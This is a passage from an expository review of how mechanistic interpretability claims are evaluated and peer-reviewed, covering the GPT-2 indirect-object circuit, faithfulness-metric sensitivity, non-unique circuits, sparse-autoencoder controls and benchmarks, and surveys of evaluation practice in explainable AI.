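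"Interpretability in the Wild" also acknowledges that it can't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the words they do, and that its main experiments didn't intervene on the MLPs, the layers that process each word's information between the attention layers. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first one left the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads depend on a large amount of computation that the explanation doesn't cover.

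One of the authors later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces activity along every path the explanation treats as irrelevant. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when all the MLPs could still pass on information, and 22% when the test allowed fewer routes. The results varied enormously between sentences. The author concluded that the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but didn't think the new figures were low enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims.

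### What is known about the reviews

ICLR told its reviewers to consider whether a paper's results were correct and scientifically rigorous. A researcher who helped the authors with their replies later praised one critical reviewer. By this account, the reviewer noticed that the paper had incorrectly defined the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", when the experiments measured only whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". This matters because GPT-2 gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and explaining why "Mary" scores higher than "John" doesn't explain why the model outputs a name at all. The researcher recalled that the authors made this clear only near the end of the process.

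The same reviewer objected to averaging the logit difference before comparing the circuit with the model. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two sentences, while the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 3, so the circuit seems to match the model perfectly, but it is off by 3 on both sentences. The helper defended the average as the right measure for this task, arguing that an explanation of good performance needn't account for noise, but agreed that the circuit does much worse if errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

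The conference's programme chairs said the main concerns were a thin discussion of limitations and some overstated claims. They asked the authors to "substantially change the writing" so that it justified every claim or stopped overstating it. According to the helper, the authors toned down several strong claims as a result, and the experience improved the helper's opinion of academic peer review. The requests were mostly about how the paper described its evidence, and the authors could meet many of them without new experiments.

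The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on ICLR's website counts 28 heads instead of the preprint's 26. It also says the task "requires logical reasoning", a phrase missing from the preprint's abstract. The chairs wanted this kind of claim justified, but it is unclear from the abstracts alone which wording is later or whether a reviewer objected to the phrase.

Another researcher, who greatly admired the paper, found it hard to read and guessed that this was partly because of the effort to conform to peer review. If qualifications added in response to the chairs made the paper harder to read, the more accurate claims may have been worth it.

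### What interventions add to a deletion test

These experiments work much like a deletion test on an image, but they test a much more specific claim. Wang and colleagues predicted what each class of heads contributes, and a prediction such as "these heads pass on a position, not a name" could easily have been wrong. The replacement values came from the model's own activity on similar sentences, so they were probably less disruptive than grey squares are to an image classifier. But fixing most of the heads at their averages still puts the model in a state that no real sentence produces.

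Passing such a test shows that the heads can produce the behaviour under the chosen intervention. It doesn't show whether a different intervention would give the same result, or whether another explanation would pass equally well. Later researchers studied both questions, and this section uses their papers in place of any reviews of them.

### The same circuit with different scores

Researchers testing a circuit have to decide what to remove and what to put in its place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. It then retested the indirect-object circuit with several variations of the method.

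The original test removed whole heads, although the circuit also specifies which connections between heads matter. When Miller and colleagues removed individual connections instead, the scores rose substantially. When they limited the removal to the word positions that the circuit leaves out, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so it leaves out components that work against the right answer. The result is more worrying because this version of the test best matched the original hypothesis.

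Other choices mattered too. Scores fell when the researchers took replacement values from a single other sentence instead of an average, or removed components at every word position. They rose when the average covered more sentences, and they were higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first. Even the order of the arithmetic made a difference. If *m* is the model's logit difference on a sentence and *f* is the circuit's, the score could be either of

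$$100\times\frac{\text{mean}(f)}{\text{mean}(m)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 100\times\text{mean}\left(\frac{f}{m}\right)$$

If the model's differences on two sentences are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the first formula divides 3 + 2 by 4 + 1 to get 100%. The second averages 75% and 200% to get 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had used the first, which gave lower scores on the real data.

Miller and colleagues also confirmed the ICLR reviewer's worry about averages. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The middle half of the per-sentence scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few extreme scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

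They don't conclude that one method is always right. Replacing a head's output with zeros also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test has to include whatever produces that information. Replacing the output with an average preserves the information, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Because these are different tasks, a score is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which one it measures.

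The problem also occurs in newer models and other components. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families, using questions in ordinary language. In one of its studies, replacing activity with zeros led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing it with activity from another input.

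### Models with a known circuit

One way to settle such disputes is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance. Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. Because the model isn't trained, researchers know which program it runs. When they instead plant a signal in the training data, they still have to find out whether the network learned to use it.

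Miller and colleagues studied two of these models. One calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter "x". Part of its program uses each character's position, which an attention head receives through a connection from the input. If researchers replace the activity on that connection with zeros, the model loses this information and fails, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. If they instead use activity from the same position in another text, the position information stays the same and the model works as before, so by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit.

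An earlier evaluation had used the first answer as ground truth while testing three algorithms that searched for circuits by the second method or an approximation of it. None of them fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues changed the answer to match the method, adapted two of the algorithms to score individual connections, and found that all three could recover the circuit perfectly. The algorithms had scored lower partly because their results were compared with a circuit defined by a different method. So even when researchers know the program completely, there is no single correct circuit until they specify what counts as removing a part.

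### When many explanations fit

The other open question is whether different circuits would also pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Its first example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical steps give the same outputs, and each is a different explanation of how a network could compute XOR. For example, the network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

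The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron as a logical step consistent with its activity, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. They also started with two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that carried out their steps. To check a match, they changed a step in the procedure, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. Both procedures passed perfectly, in a total of 159 arrangements.

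The 85 circuits are weaker evidence against work like Wang and colleagues' than they may appear. They only had to reproduce the right outputs, which is close to the first of the three criteria. Requiring completeness would rule out some of them, because a circuit that ignores a working duplicate elsewhere in the network is incomplete. The 159 arrangements are harder to dismiss, since they all passed a test based on interventions. Researchers also can't use completeness to decide how to interpret the neurons in a circuit they have found.

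The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that tiny networks may be a poor guide to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should have to show why. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since simplicity didn't single out one candidate in their experiments.

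They also discuss whether researchers need a unique explanation. Several explanations may work equally well for predicting or controlling a model. For example, the indirect-object circuit helped its discoverers predict errors on sentences with two repeated names, and it would have been useful for that even if another circuit fitted the original sentences just as well. Uniqueness matters more when someone wants to know what the model actually does, for instance to rule out a hidden fault, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may give different predictions for the next one.

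*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results to a paper at any time. The history of the indirect-object circuit gives this proposal some support, since one of the circuit's discoverers reported the causal scrubbing results in an online comment rather than in the paper, and Miller and colleagues published their tests the year after the conference.

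### A shared benchmark

Common tests are another response to the same problem. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to establish whether new methods are real improvements. The benchmark has two tracks, four tasks and five models, and methods score higher when they recover the relevant causal pathways or variables precisely and concisely. If everyone uses the same models, tasks and scoring rules, a method can't score higher just because its developers chose a convenient test.

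A benchmark has to fix one set of choices, and the Tracr experiments show that a method can score lower because it removes components in a different way from the one used to define the correct answer. A good score on pretrained models is therefore evidence that a method finds components that matter under the benchmark's interventions. The score can't establish that a person's description of those components is correct, because nobody knows the full program those models run.

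## Sparse autoencoders, reviewed from 2023 to 2026

The indirect-object circuit is a list of attention heads, which are components of GPT-2's architecture. Such components don't always make good units for an explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activity spread over many neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find those directions.

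Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so there is no ground truth for checking the directions a sparse autoencoder finds. The main case is Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which ICLR accepted for 2024. This section uses the paper's October 2023 preprint in place of its review thread. For later work, it uses published papers and conference listings in place of reviews, and it includes no reviews from the ICLR 2027 round.

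### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and record its internal activity at one layer. Each recording is a list of numbers, *x*. The autoencoder turns *x* into feature activities $c_i$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the features' directions $f_i$:

$$c=\text{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i c_i f_i$$

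In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the directions are the rows of *M*. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to minimise

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\alpha\sum_i c_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once, and α sets its strength.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, with activities (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity exactly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The penalty is 7α for the first solution and 5α for the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes that feature's activity slightly too low. If α is 0.2, the total loss is lowest at 4.9 instead of 5, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises.

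Neither term depends on what the language model does with the activity afterwards, so a low total doesn't show that the model uses the features. *Methodological disaster zone* describes a dilemma over how much sparsity to demand. Without any such demand, an autoencoder this large could simply copy its input, which would explain nothing. As researchers demand more sparsity, the features seem more interpretable but the autoencoder becomes less trustworthy. Cunningham and colleagues varied α and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy with no natural stopping point, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break the activity down.

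### The evidence in the ICLR 2024 paper

The simplest way to judge a feature is to read the texts that activate it most. Cunningham and colleagues found one that was active mainly on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the score of "s", as in "let's", more than that of any other next token. The feature's effect therefore matched what activated it. But they found the feature by taking a sentence with an apostrophe and looking for whatever was most active there, so the example shows that such features exist, but not that they are typical.

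To judge features in bulk, they used an automated score that OpenAI researchers had devised. GPT-4 reads five text fragments that strongly activate a feature and writes a description. GPT-3.5 then sees only the description and predicts the feature's activity on each token of ten new fragments, five that activate it strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. These are the first five features from one layer, in the autoencoder's arbitrary order:

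| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

All five descriptions are plausible, but the second was worse than no description for predicting its feature's activity. Showing the first five features rather than the best five gives readers a fairer idea of the method.

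The score comes from a form of forward simulation in which a language model replaces the human participant. Strong activations dominate the score. If a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.97 even though the description missed the activation on the last token. The test also draws half its fragments from strong activations, the kind of sampling that made correlation unreliable in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests. Cunningham and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and repeated the scoring with random fragments only. The scores fell considerably, but their features still scored higher than the alternatives.

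Those alternatives were single neurons, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The comparison used 150 features from each method. The autoencoder's features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, but by layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA's, and in the final layer they scored little better than any alternative.

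The third kind of evidence came from an intervention on the indirect-object task. Cunningham and colleagues ran a larger model, Pythia-410M, on a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, and on a copy with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They copied feature activities from the second run into the first, one feature after another, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for "Vanessa". They needed to copy fewer features than PCA components to get equally close. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, and this control isolates what the penalty contributes. The intervention is the paper's best evidence about the model's own computation, though it covers a single task.

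Cunningham and colleagues reported that replacing the activity in one layer of Pythia-70M with their autoencoder's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so the reconstruction had lost a lot of the information the model needed. They nonetheless write in the abstract that the work indicates that it is possible to "resolve superposition in language models". The same sentence appears in ICLR's proceedings, where the paper is listed as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), so the paper's broadest claim remained after peer review.

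### The same scores from an untrained model

The random directions in that comparison came from a trained model. The comparison helps to show that an autoencoder finds better directions than chance would, but not that the language model had learned anything those directions describe. To test that, researchers need to train an autoencoder on an untrained model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on each trained model and on three versions of it without learned computation. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In the third, they did the same but kept the learned embeddings, the lists of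 numbers that represent each token at the input. As a negative control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent representation.

The researchers took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. In the main test, they marked tokens in a text, and the language model used the description to judge whether these were the tokens that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, and only the noise control scored about 0.5.

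A second measurement did separate the trained models from the untrained ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there are more abstract. In the untrained models it stayed low, so features kept responding to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, so they get good scores.

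Untrained models may have such features because of the text itself. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse combination of features, $x=Dz$, where *z* is mostly zeros and the columns of *D* are directions. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix *W* produces

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse *z* is the same, and an autoencoder can still recover it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible cause and leave open how much it explains. If it is right, the autoencoder correctly describes the random network by capturing the structure of language that has passed through it. Yona and Greenfeld had made a similar point about saliency maps. Heap and colleagues' results show that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. The results don't show that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models, and the researchers explicitly don't claim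 that.

### Autoencoders that barely learn

Another control keeps the trained language model and restricts the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activity generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder was given the right number of features and sparsity. When every direction was equally common, three types explained about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all of those were the most common ones.

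At least on data like this, an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well while getting almost all the features wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical paper that ICLR published in 2026, also concludes that the method generally fails to recover all the true features. But TopK's near-perfect result on the easier data shows that the type of autoencoder matters a great deal. The artificial features were also independent of one another, which real features are unlikely to be.

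For the language model Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions stayed fixed at random values or could move only a limited distance from them. Two of the measures came out as follows:

| Measure | Fully trained | Directions kept near a random start | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
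| Causal editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The editing test checks whether changing some features makes the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. On automated explanations, the restricted autoencoder in the middle column scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders and that current measures can't show that the features are meaningful.

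"Match" is accurate only for the baseline in the middle column, and that baseline is only partly random. Its directions could change as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so the autoencoder could still learn a lot. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction unrelated to its starting point. That is about thirty times the typical similarity between two random directions, which is about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of this model's activity. When the directions were completely fixed, the results for reconstruction and editing were clearly worse, so those two measures do respond to learning.

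Sparse probing looks for the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as positive sentiment. In one comparison, autoencoders with fixed random directions and fully trained ones both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so researchers who report such a feature especially need to compare it with results from a random autoencoder.

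### Had reviewers asked for these controls?

The preprint and proceedings don't show whether ICLR's reviewers asked Cunningham and colleagues for a comparison with an untrained model in 2023. The idea was already in use, as researchers had randomised weights to test saliency maps since 2018. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues had also compared autoencoders on trained and random one-layer models. The one-layer report came out on 4 October 2023, the day Cunningham and colleagues last revised their preprint.

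If a reviewer had insisted on comparing against a random model in 2023, the results might have been reassuring. In the one-layer comparison, the automated scores separated the trained model from the random one well. Adam Karvonen and others found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues themselves got relatively low scores for untrained versions of the smallest models, including Pythia-70M, the model used for most of the scores in the ICLR 2024 paper. The gap between trained and untrained models narrowed only as the models grew. The control was valuable because it showed that a score which worked on small models couldn't be trusted on large ones, and a single request in 2023 would probably not have revealed that.

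One public review, posted on the preprint review site PREreview, does discuss such a control. It covers InterPLM, a preprint that applied sparse autoencoders to a model of protein sequences. The reviewers credited the authors with comparing their features with randomised embeddings and with single neurons. They then asked how stable the features were when a protein sequence varied, and wanted a harder test of steering, which means changing a model's output by turning a feature up or down. The authors had steered the model towards a regular repeat of one amino acid, which is easy to see in the sequence itself, and the reviewers suggested trying a whole family of proteins. Because the preprint already included the random comparison, the reviewers could concentrate on what the features were useful for.

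Alice Rigg compiled a public spreadsheet of ICLR 2025 submissions and their review scores by searching titles for words such as "mechanistic", "interpretable", "sparse" and "SAE" (sparse autoencoder). She skimmed about 4,000 titles and picked those that interested her, so the list is not a representative sample. The scores are undated and may predate the authors' replies. In the first hundred rows, 16 submissions with scores have "sparse autoencoders" in the title. Their average ratings range from 2.5 to 7.8 out of 10, with a median just under 5.

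For 5 of the 16 papers, the reviewers' highest and lowest ratings were at least five points apart. The top-rated paper, *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), got 3, 8, 8, 10 and 10, and ICLR published it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues) got 3, 3, 5 and 8 and appeared at ICML instead. Heap and colleagues based their scoring on its methods. It is unclear from the ratings whether the reviewers disagreed about the evidence in either case.

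ICLR published Heap and colleagues' paper in 2026. Korznikov and colleagues cite an earlier version with a bolder title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The final title is about the metrics, which fits the evidence better, but it is unclear whether a reviewer prompted the change. The review thread could answer this only partly, because the reviews were reset that year. ICLR (2026) explained that the new area chairs had to infer how the discussion would have ended. It found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, which is somewhat reassuring about the decisions, though the record of the exchanges is still incomplete.

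### SAEBench and the reliability of the scores

Reviewers need shared measures to compare a new autoencoder with older ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, ICML 2025) assembled eight and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. The measures cover interpretability, how cleanly features separate different concepts, and practical uses such as making a model forget something. Improvements on the usual proxies, such as reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably bring better practical results. One type, called Matryoshka, did slightly worse than others on the proxies but much better at separating concepts, and its lead grew as the autoencoders got larger. A reviewer who looked only at reconstruction error would have preferred methods that separate concepts less well.

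Chanin, one of the researchers behind SAEBench, later tested the benchmark itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines how much each score changed when only the random seed changed, whether it agreed with ground truth on artificial data, and whether it distinguished earlier from later stages of training. Two of the measures failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them at all. The others were noisier than researchers had assumed.

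A further weakness of automated explanation scores is that they depend on two language models and many small decisions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied these decisions for four kinds of score on two models. They found that the scores don't reflect stable properties of the features, and that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation. A feature that scores 0.6 in one paper may therefore not be more interpretable than one that scores 0.5 in another. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* removes one source of noise by dropping the written description, and compares the resulting scores with human evaluations on similar tasks.

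### AxBench and the replies to it

If a feature really stands for a concept, turning it up should make the model write about that concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, which ICML selected as a spotlight paper, compared this kind of steering with simpler methods on two Gemma models. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the original instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

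$$\frac{3}{1/r_1+1/r_2+1/r_3}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for text that repeats "baseball" endlessly. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were not competitive for steering or for detecting concepts in text.

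Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. Some features mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly affect the output, and few do both strongly. In one example, a feature is active on the word "primary". Turning it up high made the model produce "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering with a feature for hair produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

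To find features of the second kind, they turn each one up while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the words associated with the feature become. They then discard features with a low score on this test. The table gives steering scores for two layers of the larger Gemma model:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |
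| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Sparse autoencoder, from AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, strictest selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, which is about right if they are comparing with AxBench's published figures. But their own run with all features already scored well above those figures, so part of the gain came from something other than feature selection. The strictest selection multiplied that run's score by 1.9 in one layer and only 1.2 in the other. Discarding a feature also seems to remove its concept from the average, whereas the other methods' figures cover every concept. Even with these advantages, the best result was about half that of prompting.

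Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They suspected that the features' labels were at fault, since language models had written them from examples. They instead labeled features by matching them to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active on posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. They kept features that also passed Arad and colleagues' output test, took the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, the autoencoders came close to LoRA but still fell short of prompting.

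This shows that AxBench underestimated what the best features can do, but not that a user who needs a particular concept will find a good feature for it, because Jørgensen and Hansen began with the matches that worked. Their method also requires labelled data, and one of the main attractions of sparse autoencoders was that they didn't. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control a model. It matters more if steering is meant as evidence about the features, since a feature could correctly describe part of the model's computation and still steer the model less effectively than a prompt.

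It is uncertain whether more intelligible features are also more useful. To examine this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. Jørgensen and Hansen summarise the result as some correlation, clearest for very sparse autoencoders of one type, but their own experiments suggest that high sparsity may not be needed. Steering looked better on the indirect-object task, where researchers could use the known circuit to work out which features to expect. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* reports that editing the model with autoencoder features worked almost as well as editing it with the expected ones. Those autoencoders were trained on sentences from the task itself, which makes the features easier to find than in an autoencoder trained on general text.

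### Looking for concepts nobody has named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the disappointing results with the enthusiasm by separating two uses. AxBench tests whether researchers can act on a concept they have already chosen, and there are other tools for that. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at suggesting concepts nobody had thought to look for, in audits of AI models and social and health research.

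The distinction is sensible because a suggestion can be useful without being right. Suppose an autoencoder trained on a language model's activity as the model reads doctors' notes finds a feature for remarks about missed appointments. Researchers can then use medical records to check whether such remarks predict worse outcomes, which provides the ground truth that the feature lacks. It doesn't matter much whether the language model learned the feature or merely passed on a pattern in the text, as an untrained model might.

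An auditor who finds a feature for deception has to establish that the model uses it, and Heap and colleagues' results mean that a good description of the feature is not enough to show this. Failing to find such a feature proves even less. Cunningham and colleagues mention the ambition of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it will not behave dangerously. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, however, the features that autoencoders missed were mostly rare, and a dangerous behaviour might well depend on a rare feature.

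### Work that laboratories publish themselves

Some of the most influential research on sparse autoencoders never went to a conference. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its own interpretability site, followed in May 2024 by a report on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model. Stephen Casper responded to the second report in *EIS XIII*, part of his series of critical posts on interpretability. He objected to sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He also complained that the report left out earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which a neuron seems to have a clear meaning until researchers look at a different dataset. He wrote that "normally, problems like this are mitigated by peer review".

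Casper's criticism of the wording is reasonable, but the record only partly supports his confidence in peer review. The paper that ICLR accepted in 2024 kept its claim about resolving superposition, even though the reconstruction badly damaged the model's predictions. Bricken and colleagues' unreviewed report from October 2023 included a comparison with a random model. It also admitted that they had looked for a simple measure of whether an autoencoder was working and had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They put all the features from 90 autoencoders online, with the texts that activated them, so that readers could check whether the report's examples were typical. Some laboratories also submit their work for review, as OpenAI did with Gao and colleagues' paper.

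No one can hold up an unreviewed report until its authors add an experiment or withdraw a claim. Anthropic's interpretability team has sometimes invited outside researchers to comment and printed their remarks with the report. Well-informed commenters can catch errors, and a replication by one of them can be worth more than a referee's opinion. But the authors choose whom to invite, and they can publish whatever the commenters say. The open platform that Lan and colleagues propose would let critics attach their objections where readers of the original would find them, though it would not let them block publication either.

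## Whether evaluation practice changed, and how far reviewing explains it

The most careful count across interpretability papers so far shows a modest improvement in the evidence researchers offered in the years up to 2020. Such a count has to cover many papers, because individual review threads can't show whether researchers in general now offer better evidence.

### What published papers contain

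In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining a model, and recorded the evidence each paper gave for its method in the main text.

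| Evidence in the paper | Share of papers | Trend from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes only, such as a few example maps | 33% | Falling |
| Quantitative evaluation | 58% | Rising slightly |
| User study | 22% | Flat, at around 20% |

The last two categories overlap, since a paper can contain both. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field. Two earlier surveys had found any real evaluation in only 5% and 21% of papers. Nauta and colleagues conclude that practice was maturing, but acknowledge that their choice of conferences may have contributed to the difference.

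By 2020 authors were reporting more quantitative evaluations, but many of these could not show that an explanation was faithful to the model. In the catalogue of automated tests, about 60 papers compared explanations with what people expected from their knowledge of the subject, for example by measuring whether a saliency map overlapped an object's outline. Such overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness. About 30 papers deleted or added features step by step, 18 used synthetic data with a planted answer, and 5 randomised the model's weights, a test introduced only in 2018.

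The title search also missed some relevant work. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, for instance, has none of the search words in its title.

### Why another count found fewer than 1%

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, a common name for this field, in the publications database Scopus. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

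Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, so a paper that mentioned its user study only in the main text counted as having none. The 0.7% is therefore a lower limit, and the paper's title is stronger than its method supports. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten studies, the figure would still be only 7%. That is about a third of the figure Nauta and colleagues found by reading the main text of every paper in their sample.

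The samples also differ. The earlier count covered new methods at selective conferences, while the Scopus search could include papers that merely applied an existing method to a hospital's data, where researchers had less reason to run a user study. The studies also classify evaluations differently. Nauta and colleagues count comparing saliency maps with outlines that people drew earlier as quantitative evaluation, but Suh and colleagues count it as no human validation. The later study also gives no yearly rates, so it can't show whether practice improved or declined.

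Of the 128 human studies it covers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many measured plausibility at best, because they asked participants little more than whether they found a method explainable, or compared its explanation with an obviously worse one.

A shortage of tests no longer excuses weak evaluation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) collected automated measures from 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review in TMLR. They did not count how many new papers use these measures, but write that the field still has no standard procedure and no agreement on which measures are appropriate. With so many available, authors can easily find one that favours their method.

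### Two assessments from 2026

Biologists use explanations to learn which parts of a DNA sequence affect a model's prediction. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) used a language model to extract how 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 had validated such explanations. According to the extracted data, 86% used only one explanation method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and 2.81% ran a laboratory experiment. Most papers reported one to three successes and did not report whether other cases had failed.

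These percentages are approximate. One researcher checked 100 papers and agreed with the language model's answers 98% of the time, but people tend to agree more often when they check answers that are already filled in than when they code the papers independently. The search also included abstracts containing "attention mechanism", a standard component of many models, so some of the papers may not have set out to explain anything.

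Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows why one to three successes are weak evidence. They applied five explanation methods to three models that predict where certain proteins attach to DNA. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. For the protein CTCF, the highlighted region typically covered more than half of the known attachment site. For two others, SP1 and TBP, it usually missed the site almost completely, but the researchers could easily find individual sequences where an explanation looked right.

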